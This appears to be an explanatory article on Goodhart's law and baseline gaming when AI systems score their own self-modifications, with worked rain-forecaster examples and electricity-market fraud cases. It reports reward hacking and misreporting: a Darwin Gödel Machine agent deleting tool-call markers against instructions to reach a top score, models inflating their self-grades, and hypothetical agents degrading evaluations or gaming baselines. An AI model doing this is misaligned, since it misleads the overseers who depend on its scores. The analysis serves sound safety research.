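# Goodhart's law and baseline gaming when an AI evaluates its own modifications

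## What does it mean for an AI to judge changes to itself?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the modifications, and continues as the modified system, including when it next tries to improve itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) gives roughly this definition. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea through I. J. Good, who speculated in 1966 about machines designing more capable successors, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, in practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. Current systems instead test changes and keep those that score well, so which changes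 they keep depends on what the score measures.

The version of the agent now in use, called the incumbent, proposes a change to itself, and applying the change produces a candidate. The system scores the candidate, usually on a batch of tasks. An acceptance rule then compares that score with a baseline, most often the incumbent's own score on the same tasks. A candidate that passes replaces the incumbent and proposes the next change. Otherwise, the incumbent stays and tries a different change.

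A current example is AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI built to improve an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run. At each step, a proposing agent read the earlier versions and their grades and rewrote the code of the best version so far. The rewritten agent then worked through a fixed set of engineering tasks on a fixed budget. It could see a public score as it worked, but its grade came from separate private data, and the rewrite was kept only if that grade beat the previous best. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own human-built agent. These are the company's own results, though the final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

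AIDE² departs from the scheme in one respect, because the human-built agent made every proposal in the main run and the winning agents made none. Weco also compared an improved agent with the human-built one as proposer, using three runs for each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, too close and too noisy to tell apart. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues ran on older models, each agent does read its own test logs, choose a change and edit its own code. It departs from the scheme in how it keeps changes. A new version need not beat its parent, and it enters an archive as long as it runs and can still edit code. Versions that score higher get more chances to produce new ones.

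Ren and colleagues divide an agent into a foundation model, with its numerical weights, and the scaffold around it (also called a harness), which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite only the scaffold. *RecurSciBench* (2026) mentions one system that updates weights and scaffold together, and another that can modify its own strategy for improving itself. An agent may also be able to alter the tests by which it judges changes, and its model class, meaning the set of models it can represent or choose from. For example, a weather program that could use only yesterday's rainfall changes its model class when it gains the ability to use air pressure.

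An AI can end up able to affect its scoring code even when nobody planned it. In one of the AIDE² tasks, a private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a small patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but it means that the code under test could affect the code that scored it.

The baseline needs as much care as the score, because improvement is measured against it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes this comparison in its definition, which requires an updated agent to do better than the agent before the update under comparable conditions. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve existing machine-learning algorithms, applies a strict version of this requirement. Its baseline is the algorithm already in the repository, which runs on the same hardware, with the same time budget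 and fixed evaluator, as the agent's version. Only the source code differs, so a better score has to come from the code.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the idea from that remark to Marilyn Strathern's general version, which is the best known: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

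*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that Goodhart's law, as a slogan, tends to obscure. In the paper's basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only observe a proxy M, and admits whatever has an M above some threshold. This fits self-modification closely. The candidates for admission are versions of the agent, G is the epistemic goal of predicting the world more accurately, M is a self-score that depends on data, tests or standards the agent can influence, and the threshold is the baseline.

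Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If M equals G plus random error, the candidate with the highest M probably has a good G but probably also had good luck, so its true quality will on average fall short of its score. The size of the gap depends on how much of the variation among candidates is luck. When true quality and luck vary equally (and both follow a bell curve), half of a winner's measured advantage over the average candidate is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better. It compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions the loop never used. The loop's score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 with 256. More data shrinks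 the error, but some remains as long as the measure is inexact, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant treat this variant as the most fundamental.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a proxy tracks the goal well enough in ordinary conditions, but optimization pushes the system out of those conditions. For example, a language model that samples several answers to a question tends to be right more often when the answers agree, so agreement looks like a usable substitute for an answer key. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on that substitute. Late in training, the model answered 0 to both a question about dissolving sucrose and one about the speed of a wheel, after working out the correct answer each time and discarding it. All its samples agreed, so it received full reward. Agreement was no longer evidence of correctness, because the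 model's final answers no longer depended on its working. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had found the same pattern, with the self-assigned reward jumping as accuracy on separate test questions collapsed.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention: someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the connection between proxy and goal. The crudest form is to set the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Zhang and colleagues report a clear case. They tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the underlying model wrote text as if it had run a software tool when it had not. To detect the fault, they had the agent's code insert markers into the log at every real tool call, then searched the model's prose for imitations of those markers. One version of the agent deleted the code that wrote the markers, against instructions. The model then had no markers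 to imitate, so the detector found nothing and that version earned the maximum score of 2.0, though the fault remained. Another version that had made real progress scored 1.67. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring version would have chosen the wrong one. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detection code from the agent, and such gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

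In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goals and knows what the regulator will select for. Suppose a self-modifying agent has acquired a preference for using more computing time, which its designers do not share. It drafts a hundred candidate modifications, some of which use more computing time, and tries them privately on questions like those in the test. It then submits only candidates that both use more time and happen to suit the test. The acceptance rule installs the best submission, and the preference with it, although nobody tampered with the score. A milder, related problem occurs in ordinary training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that gained reward through self-praise, and counters this partly with a rule-based check that a judge model's biases cannot affect.

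Causal and adversarial Goodhart are harder to tell apart here than in economics. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their example of a teacher changing grades is causal only if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else. A self-modifying agent is both a regulator and answerable to one. Deleting the markers was causal Goodhart if one treats the Darwin Gödel Machine and its loop as a single optimizer, but closer to adversarial if the researchers were the regulator. Even then, the agent need not have had a goal beyond the score it was given.

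Proxies can still be useful despite these problems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a formal version of Goodhart's law in which a sufficiently capable agent does disastrously by maximizing an imperfect proxy. It also contains a companion result in which some proxy still helps if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which discusses agents graded by language models, attributes the problem in practice to systems that can learn what the score responds to and can satisfy it more easily than they can do the job.

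### Log loss and the rain forecaster

Some scores are flawed even before anyone games them, so it helps to start with a sound one. Suppose an AI's only job is to give the probability, each evening, that it will rain the next day, and that it may rewrite its own forecasting model. How should it score a forecast?

Penalizing a forecaster by the distance between its forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If it forecasts 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it forecasts 100%, its expected penalty is only 0.30.

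Log loss gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and one more bit for each further halving. If the forecaster gave the outcome no chance at all, the penalty is infinite. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average penalty of 0.88 bits for saying 70% and 1.10 bits for saying 90%, and a 30% chance of an infinite penalty for saying 100%.

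This holds for every belief, not only for 70%. If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q).

The slope of L with respect to q is proportional to (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss has its only minimum at q = p. A forecaster therefore does best in expectation by reporting exactly what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if honest reporting is the only way to do best.

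A forecaster that gives a 50% chance of rain every day has a loss of exactly 1 bit a day whether or not it rains, which makes 1 bit a natural baseline for no forecasting skill. The incumbent, model A, averages 0.60 bits a day, so it is a decent forecaster with plenty of room to improve. Its loss is close to the 0.61 or so expected from a forecaster that always gives either 85% or 15% and is right about those odds, meaning that it rains on 85% of the days when it gives 85% and on 15% of the others.

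The obvious acceptance rule is to run a candidate on the same days as model A and adopt it if its average loss is below 0.60. A candidate at 0.55 would replace A, and 0.55 would become the new threshold. This rule is subject to regressional Goodhart because luck alone would typically move the 85-or-15 forecaster's one-month average by about 0.16 bits, so the comparison needs many days.

Luck is the easier problem to handle. Propriety guarantees that honest forecasts have the lowest expected penalty, but it assumes that the forecast cannot affect the probability p and that the penalty applies whatever happens. It doesn't restrict who picks the days to score, which number a candidate's average must beat, or whether the rule rewards anything besides accuracy. An agent that modifies itself may influence all of these, which leads to two kinds of failure.

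Baseline gaming makes a change look like an improvement by worsening, replacing or resetting the score that the candidate has to beat. A candidate with a loss of 0.80 bits a day is a poor successor to model A, but it appears to be a large improvement if the rule compares it with the constant 50% forecast instead.

Model-class laundering makes a change look like an improvement by altering the model class, or the language the agent uses to describe its models, without improving the agent's predictions. For example, if the acceptance rule favours simple models, the agent might adopt a new language in which its preferred model has a very short description.

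"Baseline gaming" is mostly self-explanatory. "Model-class laundering" is not an established term, but a convenient label for a family of related failures that have no common name. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, uses "laundering" differently, to mean rewriting copied agent code so that it reads as a different program.

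## Why can a rising score leave the agent knowing less?

Even with a fair baseline and a fixed model class, an agent's self-score can improve while its forecasts get worse, because log loss only compares forecasts with the observations that reach the scoring program. The agent may be able to choose those observations or change them before they get there. If the score rewards surprise instead of accuracy, the agent gains more from noise than from anything it could learn.

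The easiest way for the agent to raise its score is to choose which observations it is tested on. Model A, the incumbent rain forecaster, loses 0.60 bits a day in its home town. In a desert town where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster that says 1% every day loses only 0.08 bits a day on average, knowing nothing except how often it rains there. Suppose the agent picks the towns. It proposes a candidate that does worse than model A at home, losing 0.70 bits a day, and says 1% every day in the desert. If the agent takes half of the candidate's test days from the desert, the candidate's average loss is 0.39 bits a day, so it replaces model A.

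Every forecast in this example is honest. Log loss compares two forecasters fairly when they forecast the same days, but some days are much easier to forecast than others. Mittal and Gupta (2026) found in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* that progress measured on data an agent chose itself overstated its real progress by a factor of about 40. An agent that writes its own test questions has even more control over what it is tested on.

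### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts affect many of the events they predict, though not rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the usual assumption that the forecaster doesn't influence the event to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it explicitly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out what happens without that assumption.

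In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Only three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are self-fulfilling, meaning that the run then has exactly the announced probability. All three are honest, but the expected log loss is 0.97 bits at 60% and only 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The best score comes from a forecast of about 97%, which raises the probability of a run to about 94% and has an expected loss of 0.36 bits. An AI that minimizes log loss and accounts for its own influence would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to cause the run.

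The problem extends beyond log loss. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only self-fulfilling forecast doesn't have the best expected score. Under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also found that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired, but no such rule exists for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed rules that do deter it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

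### The delusion box

A forecaster that can reach the rain gauge can achieve almost no loss without influencing the weather. It can cover the gauge, so that the record shows no rain, and then forecast dry days. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using an imaginary device called the delusion box.

Their agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Observations from the outside world, which the paper calls the inner environment, pass through the box before the agent receives them. Each action combines an ordinary action in the world with a program for the box. The program can replace any observation with another. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.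 Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

They compare four agents, which differ in what they maximize and in how they weigh the future. The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is half the maximum reward, this threshold is two-thirds.

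A goal-seeking agent receives utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and more utility for reaching it sooner. It programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.

The prediction-seeking agent is most like the rain forecaster. It gets one point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Its predictions then become perfect, and it learns nothing further about the world. It loses more information than the reinforcement-learning agent, which can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact.

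The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time. Observations that it wrote itself help little, because they are consistent with every environment that contains a delusion box. The agent needs real observations to distinguish between those environments. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it will not consistently use the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it can lose reward only by losing the code that controls the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder problem, because it needs information about possible dangers but makes prediction errors while gathering it. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more cautious but continues to explore. Ring and Orseau conclude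 that only this agent behaves as its designers intended, and that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. They also remark that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box. Requiring proof that a rewrite increases expected reward does not prevent self-deception when self-deception really does increase the agent's reward.

Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are incomplete as proofs. Ring and Orseau's statement about the knowledge-seeker assumes an ideal version that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not prove, that a learning version will come to behave the same way.

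Randomness is a bigger difficulty, because Ring and Orseau's agent chooses actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible. If the box could produce truly random digits, every digit would be a surprise. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent may prefer real observations if programs in the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot already predict its environment. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates a similar trap without a box. In its simulated world, a tile next to the agent's starting position emits random signals. Two knowledge-seeking agents that value unpredictable inputs stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third, which values observations only insofar as they change its beliefs, ignored the tile and explored normally.

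The same distinction applies to any reward for curiosity. Even a perfect forecaster loses 1 bit on every toss of a fair coin, so an agent rewarded for its errors could watch coins forever and learn nothing. In one experiment by Mittal and Gupta, such an agent spent about half of its training on pure noise.

Hibbard instead proposed defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world rather than directly on its observations. An agent that knows it has covered the rain gauge would then have no reason to count the dry record as success. He supports this with two worked examples but no general proof. The approach also requires the designer to know enough about the world in advance to specify which parts of the learned model matter.

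### Language models that grade themselves

Language models can have a much simpler version of the delusion box. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of earning it.) In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. A control group had outside rewards and no self-grading.

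When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and its own grades determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the rewards came from outside. Africa and Ting give a short proof of why this should happen. Suppose honest work earns at most r, which is below 1, and an action that earns the maximum reward of 1 is always available. Taking that action now is better than honest work by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values the future, because the agent can repeat it at every later step.

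The proof describes an ideal optimizer, and the models behaved less consistently. Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades had no effect on reward, so not all of the inflation came from the incentive. The experiment covered only two models, three simple tasks and 500 rounds of training. Larger models may inflate their grades less, or do so more subtly.

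Training a model on its own majority answers can cause the collapse described earlier or a less obvious loss. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports pooled results from three models. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, although their single-attempt success rate stayed flat or rose. An acceptance rule based on single attempts would have approved the change.

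Self-generated rewards can still be useful. According to the same review, majority voting on small sets of problems raised one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when such training works as an open question.

### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart effects

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when a flawed score is still useful by looking at how often it makes very large errors. It uses a simple model in which the score M equals the goal G plus an error ξ. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the model to cases in which the error depends on the goal. Optimizing in this model means keeping only the candidates with M above a threshold m, then raising m. The outcome depends on the average G among the candidates that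 pass, written E[G | M > m], and on whether M and G remain correlated among them.

- With no Goodhart effect, M and G stay positively correlated and the average G rises to its maximum.
- With a benign effect, the correlation falls to zero but the average G still rises to its maximum.
- With a weak effect, the average G stays below some level short of its maximum, however high the threshold.
- With a strong effect, the average G falls to its minimum.

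El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier definitions relied on correlation alone. They called the effect weak when the correlation fell to about zero, and strong when it became negative.

The result depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a bell curve, which has a light tail, they become rare very fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, doubling the size of an error only divides its frequency by a fixed number, so enormous errors still occur occasionally.

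If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. With independent errors, this is the familiar regressional Goodhart, in which luck inflates the highest scores but further selection still helps. If the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one, very high scores come almost entirely from error. When the two are also independent, the effect is weak, meaning that a high enough score is little evidence of quality, so further selection stops helping.

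Majka and El-Mhamdi obtain a strong effect by making large errors more likely when quality is low. In their example, G is never negative and averages 1 (it follows an exponential distribution), and the error follows a power law. For high thresholds,

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η / m)^(b − 1),

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b makes large errors rarer. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 20 gives an average quality of (1/20)² = 0.0025. The approximation is poor at low thresholds, but integrating the distributions directly gives the whole pattern:

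| Threshold for the score | Candidates that pass | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1.0 |
| 5 | About 1 in 16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | About 1 in 100 | 0.14 |
| 20 | About 1 in 400 | 0.0025 |

An agent that searches over many modifications improves if it keeps roughly the best one in 16, but if it keeps the best one in 400, its true quality is close to zero even though its score is much higher. The agent can't detect the turning point from the scores, because they rise throughout. More computing power for the search would make the result worse.

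The choice of distributions changes the numbers and the direction of some effects. When goal and error are independent, heavier-tailed errors make the problem worse. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. With b = 4, average quality at a threshold of 20 would be only about 1/8,000. An agent's designers would therefore need to know both how large the errors can be and which candidates have them.

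Selecting the highest-scoring candidates can backfire even when the score correlates strongly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.99, the limit is about 14%. They also simulated choosing a recommendation algorithm using a score that underestimated how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. The score had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the top-scoring candidate out of 100,000 had a goal value of 986, while the best available had 56,539.

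Heavy tails can matter even for the rain forecaster, whose log loss can never improve past zero. A candidate's true loss has no upper limit, so the gap between its self-score and its real performance can still be huge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the danger in such cases would depend mostly on how bad the worst candidates are, but they call this discussion speculative because their theorems do not cover it.

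Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require knowing the distribution of the error. Knowing that distribution requires knowing the goal, which for general-purpose AI is too complicated to write down. They conclude that developers should limit optimization itself. The argument is weaker for an epistemic goal, since anyone can compare a forecaster's probabilities with a rain gauge that nobody has tampered with. But checking a few dozen ordinary candidates would probably miss an error that appears in one candidate in 400, and a large search is likely to select a candidate with that error.

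### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

In these models of selection, the evaluation stays the same however hard the agent optimizes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, suggest that this may stop being true as agents become more capable. In their basic model, an agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation measures. They prove, under their assumptions, that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. They call this the Goodhart regime. A forecaster in this regime might neglect towns that the test leaves out.

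In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. A self-modifying forecaster could do this without altering the evaluator's code, for instance by proposing changes so long and tangled that its reviewers can check only a fraction of each one.

Wang and Huang measure an agent's capability by its budget of effort, B. They conjecture that the agent puts all its effort into its work when B is below a threshold, B*, and puts some into degrading the evaluation when B is above it. They start by assuming, which they consider plausible but open to dispute, that a more capable agent produces more complex output, so evaluations cover no more of its work and perhaps less. This could happen without any intention to deceive.

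Wang and Huang then suppose that the agent can deliberately reduce coverage further by diverting effort from its work. When the budget B is small, effort on the work is so valuable that the agent diverts none. As B grows, additional effort on the work brings diminishing returns, while the benefit of manipulation grows. The two should be equal at some budget B*. The proof is incomplete because Wang and Huang have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability. If it doesn't, the agent could switch back and forth between the regimes.

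A second conjecture follows from the first. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent may produce worse results for its designers, because the damage to the evaluation outweighs the agent's extra ability. Wang and Huang call this a capability trap.

The growing benefit of manipulation is an additional assumption that needs more justification. In the formula that Wang and Huang use for their proven results, an agent earns extra reward for the qualities that the evaluation measures, so reducing the number of measured qualities would lower its payoff. An agent also doesn't necessarily have to give up much useful work to damage an evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its log ran on older models and only had to delete some code, which suggests that where tampering is easy, it can begin well before any such threshold.

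## How can the baseline be gamed?

Baseline gaming was a problem in electricity markets before it was one for self-modifying AI. PJM, which runs the power grid in a region that includes Baltimore, used to pay large customers to cut their consumption in emergencies. It measured each customer's savings against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. One of the methods PJM allowed based this estimate on consumption in the hours around the emergency, so a customer could appear to save more by using more beforehand.

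*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes a case that FERC, the US energy regulator, investigated at Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' baseball stadium. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise, the company that managed the stadium's participation, had told them to "turn on everything" they could before an event. In August 2009, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment ahead of a one-hour test, then shut them down 15 minutes before it began. They also raised consumption before three emergencies in 2010. Witnesses told PJM that they had seen the lights on during a day when the Orioles had no game.

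PJM noticed the irregular load before it settled the 2010 payments, insisted on a different baseline and paid nothing for the extra consumption. Enerwise accepted the facts and agreed to a $780,000 penalty, but neither admitted nor denied a violation. It also returned $20,726 in profits unrelated to the lights, which it had made by promising capacity from an unreliable backup generator.

The baseline at Camden Yards was misleading, even though the meter readings and the subtraction were accurate. For the rain forecaster, gaming the baseline means raising the loss that a candidate has to beat.

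### Deletion and cycling

Suppose the system stores old versions and requires a candidate to beat the best one in storage, but the agent manages the storage. The storage holds model A, the incumbent, which loses 0.60 bits a day, and model B, which loses 0.90. The agent deletes model A, perhaps to save space, and then proposes model C, which loses 0.80. Model C counts as an improvement of 0.10 bits a day because it is compared with model B, but the forecasts are now 0.20 bits a day worse than model A's.

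A routine clean-up, or a new file format that model A cannot use, would have the same effect, even if nobody falsified a score or intended to mislead.

Changing the scoring method can also make an old baseline useless. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of research on recursive self-improvement, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this criterion drift. When a system changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, so rising scores may reflect only the change of judge. The review covers 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changes its own evaluator, grading criteria or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

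An agent can exploit a reward for progress by cycling between a better model and a worse one. Suppose it earns a reward equal to each reduction in loss but receives no penalty when the loss rises. It can switch from model A to the worse model B, then switch back and collect 0.30 bits of reward. A hundred round trips earn 30 bits, which is 50 times what it could earn by turning model A into a perfect forecaster. The stadium staff did much the same when they raised consumption so they could lower it again.

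An ordinary acceptance rule would prevent this by not allowing model B to replace model A. The danger arises in systems that reward progress and also let the agent adopt worse versions, for example to explore. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps versions that score worse than their parents, but it selects on scores rather than progress, so an agent would gain nothing by going back and forth.

### Drift and weak references

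Acceptance rules often include a tolerance, which allows a candidate to be slightly worse than the incumbent. Tests are noisy, so a rule with no tolerance would reject many sound candidates because they appeared worse. A small loss of accuracy may also be acceptable in exchange for a cheaper or simpler model.

But small increases in loss add up if the baseline moves with each accepted change. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 bits a day and the agent uses all of it every time. Model A's successor loses 0.65 bits, the next version 0.70, and so on. After eight modifications, all of which followed the rule, the loss is 0.60 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.00 bits, no better than forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day.

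In medicine this problem is called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated it for diagnostic AI, measuring quality by sensitivity (the share of ill patients a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Each proposed model was worse by ε/2 on one measure and better by ε/4 on the other, for some small ε. If the measure that worsens alternates, both fall by ε/4 every two steps. A rule that compared each proposal only with the latest approved model let both measures fall significantly below the original model's levels.

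Developers can cause this decline with good intentions, for example by using fewer input variables to make a model cheaper or repeatedly overfitting to the same training data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the errors of successive statistical tests can accumulate. Performance can therefore drift down even under a rule with no deliberate tolerance, if the rule sometimes approves a worse model by mistake.

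An agent can make a candidate look good by comparing it with a weak reference, such as the constant 50% forecast. Less obviously, it can weaken a good reference. If the agent trains model C on ten years of weather records but retrains model A on a single week of them, model C may win even though model A would have won with the same training data.

*AI4AI-Bench* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It scores each attempt to improve an algorithm on a scale where 0 is a model with no information about the task, 0.1 is the algorithm already in the repository, and 1 is the best possible result. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means they were worse than the existing algorithm. About 100 of those still scored above 0, so they would have counted as improvements if the baseline had been the uninformed model. Beating that model is therefore a useful minimum requirement, but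 it doesn't show that a candidate improves on the existing algorithm.

### Charging for losses

The obvious remedy for cycling is to penalize the agent for losses at the same rate as it is rewarded for gains. A round trip from model A to model B and back then earns −0.30 + 0.30 = 0. Mittal and Gupta study this signed progress, which sums to zero over a cycle of any length on a fixed test.

Penalties work against deletion only if the system records every replacement. If it treats the deletion of model A as a move to model B, the agent loses 0.30 and later gains 0.10 for model C, which correctly leaves it 0.20 worse off. If the system treats the deletion as routine cleanup, the agent loses nothing and still gains 0.10.

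Drift remains possible, but eight steps now reduce the agent's reward by 0.40 in total, so an agent that cares only about this reward has good reason to avoid them. An agent that also wants more computing time might accept the loss, because each candidate still passes the rule. The deductions do not fix a weak reference. If the accounts start from the constant 50% forecast, the agent gains 0.20 for adopting model C.

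This remedy can also discourage improvements that temporarily lower performance. For example, rebuilding the forecaster to use air pressure makes its forecasts worse until it has enough data to use air pressure well. The later gain eventually offsets the penalty, but an agent that strongly prefers immediate rewards may never attempt the rebuilding.

### Freezing the original baseline

A system can prevent drift by keeping a copy of model A where the agent cannot reach it and comparing every candidate with that copy. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, no accepted version can lose more than 0.65 bits a day on the test, however many modifications the agent makes. The agent can't delete model A or replace it with a weaker model. Models B and C both fail this comparison.

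Freezing the model is better than freezing its score, because some months are harder to forecast than others. A score of 0.60 from a month of settled weather could block a good candidate tested in a month of changeable weather. Running model A again on the candidate's test days avoids this, as long as the system can still run model A and gives it the same resources as the candidate.

A frozen baseline does not protect later gains. An agent that improves from 0.60 to 0.45 bits can then lose all of that improvement and still pass. If the baseline was wrong to begin with, freezing it also makes the error permanent.

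FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes an example from a paper mill in Rumford, Maine. The New England grid operator paid participants for drawing less electricity from the grid than their baseline, which it initially calculated from five business days of meter readings. It normally updated the baseline every day, but skipped days when it had accepted the participant's offer to cut consumption. A participant whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

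The mill usually generated most of its own electricity. FERC found that a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, devised a plan for the mill to turn down its generator during the five baseline days in July 2007. The mill drew 30 to 45 megawatts from the grid during the programme's daytime hours, compared with roughly 5 to 10 in the evening. It then ran the generator as usual and offered to cut consumption almost every weekday until early February 2008. It nearly always asked for the lowest price allowed, which made acceptance very likely.

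The grid operator paid $36,193 for the first day alone, although the mill had done nothing unusual to reduce its demand. The consultancy had expected the extra electricity in the baseline period to cost about $120,000, and had told the mill it could recover this within a week. FERC ordered the consultancy to pay a $7.5 million penalty and return $166,841.

The stadium staff had to turn on the lights before every event, but the mill had to inflate its baseline only once. A self-modifying agent that can influence its first evaluation has an opportunity similar to the mill's. If it forecasts carelessly at the start and scores 0.90 bits, it can later claim an improvement of 0.30 bits just by forecasting as well as it could have from the start.

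### Comparing with the best score ever

The strictest baseline is the best score any version has achieved. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, drift from model A stops after one step, because a second step to 0.70 would be 0.10 worse than the record. After an improvement to 0.45, no version scoring worse than 0.50 can pass. If the agent earns rewards only for breaking the record, it gains nothing by cycling, and deletion helps only if the agent can also erase the record.

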